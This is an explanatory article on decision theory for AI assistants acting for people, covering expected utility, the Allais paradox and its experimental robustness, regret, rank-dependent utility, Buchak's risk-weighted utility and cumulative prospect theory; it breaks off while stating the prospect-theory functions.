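# Non-expected-utility decision rules for AI agents that act for people

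## Expected utility and choosing for someone else

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Daniel Bernoulli developed an early version in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. A chooser who follows the theory assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists use the theory to explain the demand for insurance, many philosophers treat it as a norm of rationality, and designers of AI systems try to build machines that conform to it. Many people do not conform to it, and they often give up more for safety than it seems to permit. This matters in practice when software chooses for them.

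Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two people, Nate and Kate, each planning a dinner out. They can try Restaurant A, which is new and exciting but takes no reservations, or book Restaurant B, which is mediocre. Both value a dinner at A more than twice as much as a dinner at B, and both put their chance of getting into A at about 50%. Nate tries A, while Kate prefers the safer option and books B. If each of them left the choice to an AI assistant, the two assistants could have identical information about tastes and odds and still need to act differently.

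Kate is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent chooses. Her assistant is a delegated agent, an AI system that chooses and acts for a principal without the principal approving each step. Should the assistant copy her caution, correct it, or follow some other rule? The same question arises for a system that invests someone's savings or drives someone's car, where the stakes are higher. Whether Kate has departed from expected utility theory at all depends on what "utility" means.

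### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, in symbols {x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ}. Kate's sure table is the lottery {B, 1}, and trying for the better restaurant is {A, 0.5; no table, 0.5}. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the chooser prefers. The expected utility (EU) of a lottery L is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

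and the theory requires a chooser to prefer L to another lottery M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M). Set the utility of no table at 0, of B at 1 and of A at 2.5, which fits Kate's view that A is worth more than twice B. Trying for A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, against 1 for the sure table. So Nate has chosen correctly. Kate has not, if those numbers really are her utilities.

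The usual way to measure utilities is with lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We find the chance of Cardiff at which she considers a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not.

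This method assumes that she values gambles at their expected utility. Someone who dislikes gambling itself might require a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok, even if Bangkok is only halfway between the other two for her. The method would then assign Bangkok a utility of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble L is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as L. For an EU chooser, it is the amount c for which u(c) = EU(L). Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, uses it to compare how risk-averse people are. The more risk-averse of two people would accept a smaller sure amount than the other in exchange for any given gamble.

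The other tool identifies choices in which attitudes to risk do not matter. Anyone who likes money should take a 60% chance of £300 over a 50% chance of £300. In general, a lottery F first-order stochastically dominates a lottery G if, for every amount x, the probability of getting x or less is no higher under F than under G. *Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes from 2010, proves that this holds exactly when every EU chooser who never prefers less money to more finds F at least as good as G. If F dominates G and we line up the results of each lottery from worst to best, F pays at least as much as G at every position. Conversely, if F carries a higher risk than G of ending at or below some amount, a person who cares only about getting more than that amount will prefer G. An agent that picks a dominated option has therefore made a mistake, whatever its principal's attitude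 to risk. Neither of Kate's options dominates the other, because trying for A could lead to either the best possible evening or the worst.

### Independence and the sure-thing principle

Why multiply utilities by probabilities, and not combine them in some other way? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a theorem. A person's preferences over lotteries fit the EU formula, for some utility function, exactly when they meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N (transitivity). If M falls between L and N in her ranking, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M (continuity). The last condition, the independence axiom, is the one that matters most for disputes about risk aversion. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion,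 must not reverse the preference between them. With ≽ for "at least as good as", and for all lotteries L, M and N and every probability p above 0:

L ≽ M if and only if {L, p; N, 1 − p} ≽ {M, p; N, 1 − p}

In *Decision Theory* (2019), Johanna Thoma gives an example in which she prefers a game with a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer to a game with a 20% chance of a pint. She then learns that she may not get to play at all tonight. This news should not change which game she prefers, because if she does not play, the outcome is the same whichever game she chose.

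Levin's proof relies mainly on independence. By continuity, each lottery is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst lottery available. The lottery's score is the probability of getting the best one in that gamble. Independence lets the chooser replace any part of a compound lottery with its equivalent gamble without making the whole better or worse. Once she has replaced every part, the compound lottery's score is the probability-weighted average of its parts' scores, which is the EU formula.

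The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to situations where nobody supplies the probabilities. He treated options as acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, and derived the chooser's probabilities from her preferences among acts. Under the sure-thing principle, his version of independence, the choice between two options should not depend on any outcome they share in the same state of the world.

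| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

If E happens, act f yields X and act g yields Y. If E doesn't happen, both yield Z, so a preference between them can depend only on X and Y. Acts f′ and g′ are the same except that W replaces Z, which leaves the comparison between X and Y unchanged. The principle is that f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′.

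Both principles seem almost undeniable in the abstract, but whether a choice violates them depends on how the outcomes are described. Thoma's chapter discusses Machina's paradox, in which a person prefers a trip to Venice to a film about Venice, and the film to a boring evening at home. She must choose between two lotteries of 100 tickets. In both, 99 tickets win the trip, but the last ticket brings the film in one lottery and the boring evening in the other. Many people would choose the lottery with the boring evening, because the film would only remind them of the trip they had just missed. This choice violates independence if the outcomes are listed only as the trip, the film and the boring evening. The natural reply is that a film watched in disappointment is a different outcome from a film watched for pleasure, and listing the two separately removes the violation. An assistant that listed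 only "film" would choose the film lottery even for someone who would rather have the boring evening after missing the trip.

That reply is fair in the Venice case, but if every violation could be answered the same way, the axiom would rule out nothing. Thoma accepts the reply for Venice but doubts that it works for the pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, the best-known conflict between independence and people's actual preferences.

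### A sure £100 or an even chance of £300

Risk aversion can still be rational under EU theory. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma gives the example of a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. The gamble is worth £150 on average, yet many people would take the £100. EU theory can accommodate them through diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further pound adds less utility the more money a person has. If the first £100 adds more utility for someone than the next £200, the sure sum has the higher expected utility.

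If someone starts with nothing and her utility is the square root of her wealth, the sure £100 has a utility of √100 = 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √300, or about 8.66. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the square of that, £75, so she takes the £100. A person is risk-averse if she would always rather have a gamble's average payout for certain than the gamble itself. Levin gives the general result that an EU chooser is risk-averse in this sense exactly when her utility function is concave, which means that it never gets steeper as the amount of money grows.

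Strictly, though, the outcomes in the formula are a person's total wealth, and hardly anyone starts with nothing. If the same square-root chooser has £10,000 in savings, the gamble is worth £149.45 to her, almost as much as its average payout, so she takes it. She would take it if she had anything more than £12.50.

A more sharply bending curve would bring back the preference for the £100, but it would also have implausible consequences for larger bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone who maximises expected utility would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. The small refusal implies that the value of an extra dollar drops by at least an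 eleventh with every $210 of added wealth, and those drops compound until a fortune adds almost nothing. The diminishing value of extra money can therefore explain why people insure their houses, but it is a poor explanation of why they turn down small bets.

Something else seems to be going on, which the same encyclopedia entry illustrates with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys every cup as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for the chance of a very large gain. Only the second is averse to the risk itself. Her preference shows pure risk aversion, which is the risk aversion that remains after accounting for the diminishing value of extra money or goods. Kate's risk aversion may be of this kind, since her view of how good the two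 restaurants are already accounts for how much she would enjoy each dinner.

### Two readings of utility

Does pure risk aversion conflict with EU theory? Decision theorists give different answers because they mean different things by utility.

On what Thoma calls the realist reading, utility measures how strongly a person wants an outcome, or how far it advances her goals. The drinker who enjoys each cup equally then has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for no cups, one and two. The coin flip has an expected utility of 1, the same as the sure cup, so she ought to be indifferent between them. If she insists on the sure cup, she breaks the rule. A realist can allow caution about coffee or money when each extra unit adds less utility, but not pure risk aversion, which is caution about utility itself.

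On the constructivist reading, which is common among economists, utility is whatever set of numbers reproduces a person's preferences, provided that these are consistent enough to satisfy the axioms. Since the drinker prefers the sure cup, we can assign her utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 for zero, one and two cups. The coin flip then scores 0.75, less than the sure cup's 1. These numbers reflect only her caution in choosing and don't imply that she enjoys the second cup less. Kate's choice can be represented in the same way. If we take the square roots of the earlier values of 0, 1 and 2.5, trying for A scores 0.79, against 1 for the table at B.

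Clatterbuck and colleagues rely on the realist reading when they write that maximising expected utility requires strict risk neutrality, though they acknowledge in a footnote that there are ways to fit risk aversion inside the theory. The constructivist reading permits some risk aversion but still requires independence, so no assignment of utilities can reproduce the Allais pattern if the outcomes are just sums of money. It also gives little guidance because, as Thoma points out in a handbook chapter, a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms is already maximising expected utility, and a person whose preferences break them has no utility function to maximise.

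The realist needs an argument that pure risk aversion is a mistake, and the chapter summarises one from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. He argues that if utility captures everything a person cares about, then under uncertainty she should go by her best estimate of how much of it she will get. That estimate is the expectation, because for any other weighted sum, some expectation lies closer to the truth whatever happens. The coffee drinker can agree about the best estimate and still deny that a single estimate should settle her choice when she wanted a guaranteed cup.

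### Why AI objective functions are usually realist

Designers of AI systems have mostly taken the realist side, often without discussing it. In Thoma's admittedly broad description of the standard approach, they first write an objective function that specifies what the system should achieve. For a self-driving car, this covers arriving quickly, using little fuel, avoiding accidents and limiting the harm when an accident is unavoidable, with each goal weighted by how much it matters. They then program or train the system to maximise the expected value of that function. Thoma cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which defines a rational agent as one that should "select an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure".

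The numbers in such a function measure success and come from a judgement about how good each result is, without reference to the user's attitude to gambles between results. Risk enters only through the probabilities, so an ideal agent of this kind is risk-neutral about success. This neutrality is not mathematically necessary. A designer could get a cautious agent from the same maximising rule by fitting the function to a user's choices between gambles, as a constructivist would, or by taking the square root of the success score. However, the function would then no longer measure how well things had gone, and it still could not reproduce preferences that violate independence.

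If its makers follow the standard approach and give it an accurate record of how much Kate values each dinner, her assistant will send her to take a chance on Restaurant A.

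## Allais's two choices: what people choose and whether they stand by it

A constructivist could find utilities that fit Kate's choice of the safe restaurant, but no utilities fit the answers many people give to Allais's pair of choices. Allais stated his prizes in millions of francs, and later experimenters used dollars. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
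|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A, because B carries a small risk of ending up with nothing when they could have had a million for certain. They then choose D, because a 10% chance hardly differs from an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. This combination is the Allais pattern. Suppose that someone with utility function u has both preferences. With the prizes in millions:

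A over B: u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The two results contradict each other. The algebra holds whatever the shape of u, so the diminishing value of money cannot explain the pattern.

It helps to imagine that one of a hundred numbered tickets decides each lottery.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
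|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On tickets 1 to 11, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under the sure-thing principle, the result that both options share should not affect the choice, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Economists call this the common-consequence form of the paradox.

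Allais also devised a common-ratio form. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) illustrates it with a version by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so an EU chooser would prefer the same prize in both. Writers often call both forms the Allais paradox, but the evidence for them differs.

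### How common the pattern is

The experiments support a weaker claim than the statement by Clatterbuck and colleagues that most people prefer A to B and D to C. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) gathered 81 experiments on the common-consequence form from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". A preprint of their review lists 83 experiments, and more than half of the subjects chose the Allais pattern in only seven of them.

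The results depend heavily on the design. John Conlisk ran the classic version in 1989 with imaginary millions, and a second version that broke each lottery into three steps. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) compared large and small prizes, among students and in a representative sample of the Dutch population. These are some of the rates that Blavatskyy and colleagues list, with prizes in 2010 dollars:

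| Experiment | Subjects | Fits EU | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, the same in three steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary prizes up to $28 | 501 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, real prizes up to $28 | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
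| Huck and Müller, students, real prizes up to $28 | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |

In a regression on all the data, imaginary money raised the probability of the Allais pattern by about 10 percentage points, and describing the options as simple lotteries, without steps or frequencies, raised it by about 13. The effect of imaginary money is hard to separate from the effect of large prizes, because hardly any experimenter can afford to pay large prizes. In Huck and Müller's data, the size of the prizes seems to matter more than whether they are real. Among the Dutch public, small real prizes produced the pattern about as often as small imaginary ones, and imaginary prizes in the millions produced it about twice as often.

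The choice pattern also depends on the probabilities. Compared with A, lottery B moves eleven percentage points of probability away from $1 million, ten to $5 million and only one to nothing. This uneven split makes C and D look very similar. When experimenters divide the probability evenly between the best and worst results, the pattern tends to reverse. Blavatskyy ran an experiment of this kind in 2013 with 70 subjects, of whom 44% chose B and C and only 4% chose A and D.

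### Noise and the common-ratio form

The common-ratio form of Allais's paradox once looked better supported. In a 2023 review, 78% of 143 experiments produced evidence for it by the usual test. In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and four co-authors argued that random error could account for such results.

Suppose an EU chooser really prefers the sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but misjudges options a little, so she picks the $3,000 only 80% of the time. In the second pair, the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, but her errors are just as large. If the errors follow a standard logistic curve, she now picks the $3,000 option about 59% of the time. If her errors in the two choices are also independent, she will show the common-ratio pattern 33% of the time and its reverse only 12% of the time, even though she has ordinary EU preferences.

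This explanation does not work for Allais's choices over millions, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs: 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0), as the algebra above shows. A chooser who picked the safer option 80% of the time in each pair would show the Allais pattern and its reverse equally often, 16% of the time each. So simple errors of this kind cannot explain why 44% of Conlisk's subjects chose A and D and only 7% chose B and C.

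To get around the problem, McGranaghan and her co-authors asked for valuations instead of choices. With the numbers above, a subject would first name the sure sum that is as good to her as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the sum that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An EU chooser who made no errors would give the same answer m both times, since each valuation requires u(m) = 0.8u(4,000), taking u(0) as 0. Someone who puts a special value on certainty would name a higher sum the second time. McGranaghan and her co-authors found little sign of this on average, though individuals differed a great deal. Subjects whose valuations showed the effect were more likely to show it in their choices too.

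Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise distorts valuations too. When utility is curved, errors that average to zero in utility don't average to zero in money. They prove that any pair of positive average valuations could come from an EU chooser with the utility function x^γ, for some γ between 0 and 1, and errors symmetric around zero. Comparing average valuations therefore can't confirm or refute EU. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this problem, but correlated errors can bias the count.

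Their alternative is to check whether the majority changes sides. In the example, noise pulls 80% down towards 50% but never below it. By this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. But in the choices that McGranaghan and her co-authors collected, each occurs 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think this is because earlier experimenters drew their prizes and probabilities from a narrow range in which the effect is strong. The effect seems real within that range, but it would be rash to assume that it holds elsewhere. The test also compares majorities, so it is informative only to the extent that the group shares a preference.

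*Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports other violations of independence over a broad range of probabilities in both humans and monkeys. In some of the people, the violations correlated with the monkeys' violations. People might well disown a habit of choice they share with monkeys after thinking about it.

### Whether people correct themselves

When Allais put his problem to Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952, Savage chose the pattern that his own theory forbids, but he later disowned that choice. He laid the lotteries out by ticket, considered only the first eleven tickets, and decided that he would take the smaller prize for certain there, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", in a passage that *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes at the start.

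In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave subjects arguments against their choices and let them choose again, but violations persisted. The study had only 29 subjects and used imaginary money, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer experiments that meet modern standards have confirmed the result.

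Nielsen and Rehbeck began by asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, could let a rule such as independence determine their choices or choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Whenever a subject's choices broke a rule she had selected, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged. Any of these decisions might determine her pay.

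Most subjects (83%) selected independence, while only 14% selected its opposite, a deliberately unappealing rule that the experimenters included as a control. Yet 75% of those who selected independence later violated it at least once. In the resulting 96 conflicts, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule 34% of the time, dropped the rule 16% of the time and left the conflict unresolved 47% of the time. They changed their choices much more often when they had violated transitivity, in 66% of conflicts.

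Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms are often mistakes, but their own control casts doubt on this for independence. In an online version with 500 participants, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, the same rate at which they changed them to fit its opposite. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data, allowing for repeated observations from each subject. They found clear evidence of self-correction for only two of the six axioms: transitivity, and the rule that an option picked from three should also be picked from any two that include it.

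Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it. That goes too far, because the subjects dropped the rule even less often than they changed their choices. The claim also fits poorly with the paper's other suggestion, that people struggle to see how rules about mixed lotteries apply to them, since someone can keep breaking a rule they haven't understood without rejecting it.

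The experiment's less noticed result on branch independence is closer to Allais's original problem. Branch independence is the sure-thing principle applied to lotteries with known probabilities, and it covers the step from A and B to C and D. When subjects' choices conflicted with this rule, they changed their choices in 55% of cases and never simply dropped the rule, which favours Savage. But there were only 22 such conflicts, and the difference from the control rule disappears under Bayle and colleagues' method.

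Herweg and colleagues found the opposite in a redesigned experiment that also tested branch independence, though not independence itself. They removed the control rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and let subjects revise all their choices. They counted a violation as intentional if the subject stood by it and ended up not wanting the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional and 30% were mistakes, and intentional violations of branch independence outnumbered mistaken ones. In these lotteries, breaking the rule could spare a person regret. People seem willing to stand by a violation when they can see a reason for it.

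### Regret as part of the outcome

Could regret be the reason for the Allais pattern as well? Someone who chooses B and wins nothing has turned down a sure million. Someone who chooses D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with C either. If these are different outcomes, the algebra must not give them the same utility. Set u(0) at 0 and let −k be the utility of winning nothing after giving up the million. A person can then prefer both A and D, without violating EU, whenever

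0 < 0.10u(5) − 0.11u(1) < 0.01k

The regret has to be severe because it has only a 1% chance of occurring. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2, k must be greater than 1, which means the regret is worse than the million is good. If $5 million has a utility of 2 instead, k must be greater than 9.

The economist David Bell gave regret a general formula in 1982. Suppose that a person gets y dollars when the other option would have paid z. On the version that Koch and colleagues use, her utility is

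y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z))

where a larger λ means greater sensitivity to regret. The formula fits both of the majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's problem if, for example, λ is 0.003 and separate draws decide the two lotteries. The sure $3,000 then scores 2,985 against 1,580 for the gamble, and in the second pair the chance of $4,000 scores −820 against −23,664 for the chance of $3,000. But at that value of λ, winning nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 counts like losing more than $160,000. It is hard to believe that many people feel so strongly about it.

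The assumption of separate draws matters even more. If a single ticket decides both lotteries, as in the table of tickets above, a person who chooses D and draws ticket 1 also knows she has missed a million. The possible regrets on the first eleven tickets are the same in both pairs, and the other tickets give her nothing to regret. Bell's formula therefore gives the same answer in both pairs, and someone who still chooses A and D must have another reason.

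Koch and colleagues show that preferences shaped by regret can be coherent. They define an outcome as the decision a person makes together with what every available option would have produced. Expected counterfactual utility, of which Bell's formula is an example, satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms over lotteries on these fuller outcomes. The preferences violate the axioms only when we look at the money alone. They can then form a cycle, as they can in ordinary regret theory, although the paper also describes a way to derive preferences over money that are always transitive.

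Coherence in this sense is easy to achieve. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrated this in 2025 with a game of Russian roulette in which the player chooses between a one in six and a one in seven chance of death. If we assign half as much utility to surviving because of the safer choice as to surviving because of the riskier one, the theory recommends the riskier one. Koch and colleagues answer that these utilities are absurd for roulette but could suit a judge who considers needless detention worse than a failure to prevent a crime. That seems right, but the axioms allow these utilities in both cases, so we have to decide for ourselves which utilities are sensible.

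Regret can even excuse choosing a dominated option. In an example that Herweg and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one lottery pays €30 with a 20% chance and €9 with a 42% chance. A second offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so the first dominates it. But the first can pay nothing when the second would have paid €30. In the original experiment, which used smaller prizes, 42% of 90 subjects chose the dominated lottery. An agent that considered only the money would call this a mistake whatever the person's attitude to risk, but a person who hates regret might disagree.

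This kind of reply is always available, which is a problem here as it was with the film about Venice. We could equally explain the reverse pattern by saying that people enjoy having dared to choose B. If we accept such replies without further evidence, EU rules out almost nothing, so we need evidence of the regret besides the choice it is supposed to explain. We would have such evidence if, for example, a person chose differently once she knew she would never find out what the other lottery paid.

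### What an agent would have to find out

If an assistant sees its principal choose the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, once each, it has learned very little, because the error-prone EU chooser described earlier would do the same a third of the time. The assistant would need to see each choice several times and check whether her usual answer changes from one choice to the other.

If it does change, she may still regard the pair as a mistake. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) develops a way to find out, by showing people their inconsistent choices and letting them reconsider. Even if the assistant knew that she had made a mistake, it would not know which choice to change. Savage resolved his conflict by moving from D to C, but he could have been just as consistent by moving from A to B, and an assistant that guessed wrong would take risks she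 did not want. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to show whether people become more or less cautious when they revise.

If she understands the conflict and stands by both choices, the assistant can treat them as her preference, but it still needs to know why she has it. She may value certainty itself, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as rational, or she may want to avoid regret. If she wants to avoid regret, it matters whether she will learn how the rejected option would have turned out. She will often learn how a share she decided not to buy performed, but hardly ever what a meal at a restaurant she didn't visit would have been like.

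The assistant also can't safely apply what it has learned about small sums to large ones. About 7% of the students in Huck and Müller's study chose the Allais pattern for real prizes of up to $28, but 29% of a similar group did so for hypothetical prizes in the millions. For example, an assistant that had watched someone book dinners for a year might still not know how she wanted it to invest her pension.

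## Four decision rules applied to Allais's choices

An assistant whose principal stands by both A and D needs a rule other than EU. Economists and philosophers have proposed several, which are easiest to compare by scoring the same four lotteries under each. Unless stated otherwise, the utility of nothing is 0, of $1 million is 1 and of $5 million is 2.

Under EU, A scores 1 and B scores 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.09, while C scores 0.11 and D scores 0.20. An EU chooser with these utilities takes B and D. If $5 million had a utility below 1.1, she would take A and C instead, because both choices switch at that value.

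### Weighting outcomes by rank

In 1977, the economist Handa proposed building caution into the formula by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p) and changing nothing else. The resulting rule can rank a lottery below another that it dominates. Quiggin (2022) recalls in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* that the journal that published the proposal was soon flooded with comments pointing out this error.

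Suppose that w(p) = p² and that a chooser's utility equals the dollar amount. A 90% chance of $100 scores 0.81 × 100 = 81. If half of the winning tickets pay $101 instead, the lottery is better, but its score drops to 0.2025 × 100 + 0.2025 × 101, or about 41, because 0.45² + 0.45² is only half of 0.9². Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 had the same flaw. They avoided it by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before they evaluate the rest.

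No choice of w would have helped. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, prove that if each outcome's weight depends only on its own probability, and the weights in every lottery add up to 1, the rule is EU. Suppose two outcomes in a lottery have probabilities p and q, and we merge them into one outcome with probability p + q. The other outcomes keep their weights, so w(p) + w(q) must equal w(p + q). The only increasing function that meets this condition with w(1) = 1 is w(p) = p.

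Quiggin solved this problem by letting an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. He imagined a worker who has the same tiny chance of getting a job that pays $1 million a year as of earning any particular wage between $20,000.01 and $21,000. He thought it reasonable to give the million a different weight from an unremarkable wage in the middle, even though the two are equally likely.

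In rank-dependent utility (RDU), we order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and write Pᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The score is

RDU = u(x₁) + w(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where w never decreases and runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The chooser starts with the worst outcome, which she is certain to reach or beat, and adds each further improvement in proportion to the weight on doing at least that well. With w(p) = p, this is EU with its terms rearranged. With w(p) = p², the improved lottery above scores 0.81 × 100 + 0.2025 × 1 = 81.2, slightly more than before. This holds generally. If one lottery dominates another, its chance of reaching any given level is at least as high, so every improvement gets at least as much weight.

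A convex w, one that gets steeper as p rises, makes the decision-maker pessimistic. With equal chances of $10, $20 and $30, w(p) = p² gives the three outcomes weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, so the lottery is worth $15.56 instead of its average of $20. If the $20 outcome changes to $0, the $10 is no longer the worst result and its weight drops from 5/9 to 3/9. Some authors apply the weighting function to the probability of doing at least this well, and others to the probability of doing no better. Because a curve that produces pessimism under one convention produces optimism under the other, anyone who takes a weighting function from the literature should check which convention it uses.

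For Allais's lotteries, the formula gives the A and D pattern whenever

w(0.11)/w(0.10) < u($5m) < 1 + [1 − w(0.99)]/w(0.10)

There is a utility for $5 million that satisfies this if and only if 1 − w(0.99) is greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10). That is, the step from a 99% chance to certainty must count for more than the step from 10% to 11%. Under EU, both steps count for 0.01.

The sure-thing principle fails here because changing the shared prize changes how the tickets rank by prize. Ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in B but more in C. RDU keeps a weaker principle, comonotonic independence, under which a shared outcome makes no difference as long as all the options involved rank the states in the same order.

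Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, report evidence that favours rank over regret as an explanation of the Allais pattern. They asked 156 money managers to choose between prospects of up to $75,000 that depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day. Regret theory cannot produce the pattern when the same event settles every prospect, as it did here, yet 53% of the managers showed it. The prizes were apparently hypothetical, but 46% of 98 Stanford students also showed the pattern when betting up to $30 on a football game, and one in ten of the 98 played for real money.

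### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) uses the same formula, with a risk function r in place of w. Quiggin's question was how people weigh probabilities, whereas Buchak offers her theory as an account of how a rational person may weigh them, a claim with many critics. As Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, sets out the conditions, r must be continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which gives

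A: 1
B: r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
C: r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121
D: r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

So this chooser takes A and D. Her first choice is close, and she makes both choices only if the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. Below that range she takes C instead of D, and above it she takes B instead of A. If her utility were proportional to money, $5 million would have a utility of 5, B would score 1.0201, and she would take B. With a more cautious function, r(p) = p³, she would take A and D even at that utility.

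The same formula recommends the safe table at Restaurant B for Kate. With r(p) = p², trying for Restaurant A scores 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, against 1 for B, without understating how much she likes A. The formula also handles small sums better than EU can. For someone with this risk function who values every pound equally, a 50% chance of £300 is worth £75, so she takes the sure £100. Unlike the square-root chooser's choice, hers does not depend on her savings. Ahmed (2016), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, points out that the same chooser would pay up to 50 cents to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses her a dollar, although each extra cent matters to her as much as the last.

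However, r(p) = p² cannot produce the common-ratio form of Allais's paradox. To prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, she needs u(3,000) > 0.64u(4,000). To prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, she needs 0.04u(4,000) > 0.0625u(3,000), which simplifies to u(3,000) < 0.64u(4,000). Every other power of p leads to the same contradiction, because dividing both chances by four divides both weights by the same amount. An assistant that assumes a power function for convenience therefore cannot fit the choices of someone who shows the common-ratio pattern.

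### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank-dependent weights in 1992 to repair their own theory. The result, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), differs from RDU in evaluating gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, instead of final wealth. It ranks the gains and the losses separately, gives each their own weights and adds the two totals. Tversky and Kahneman used these functions:

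v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

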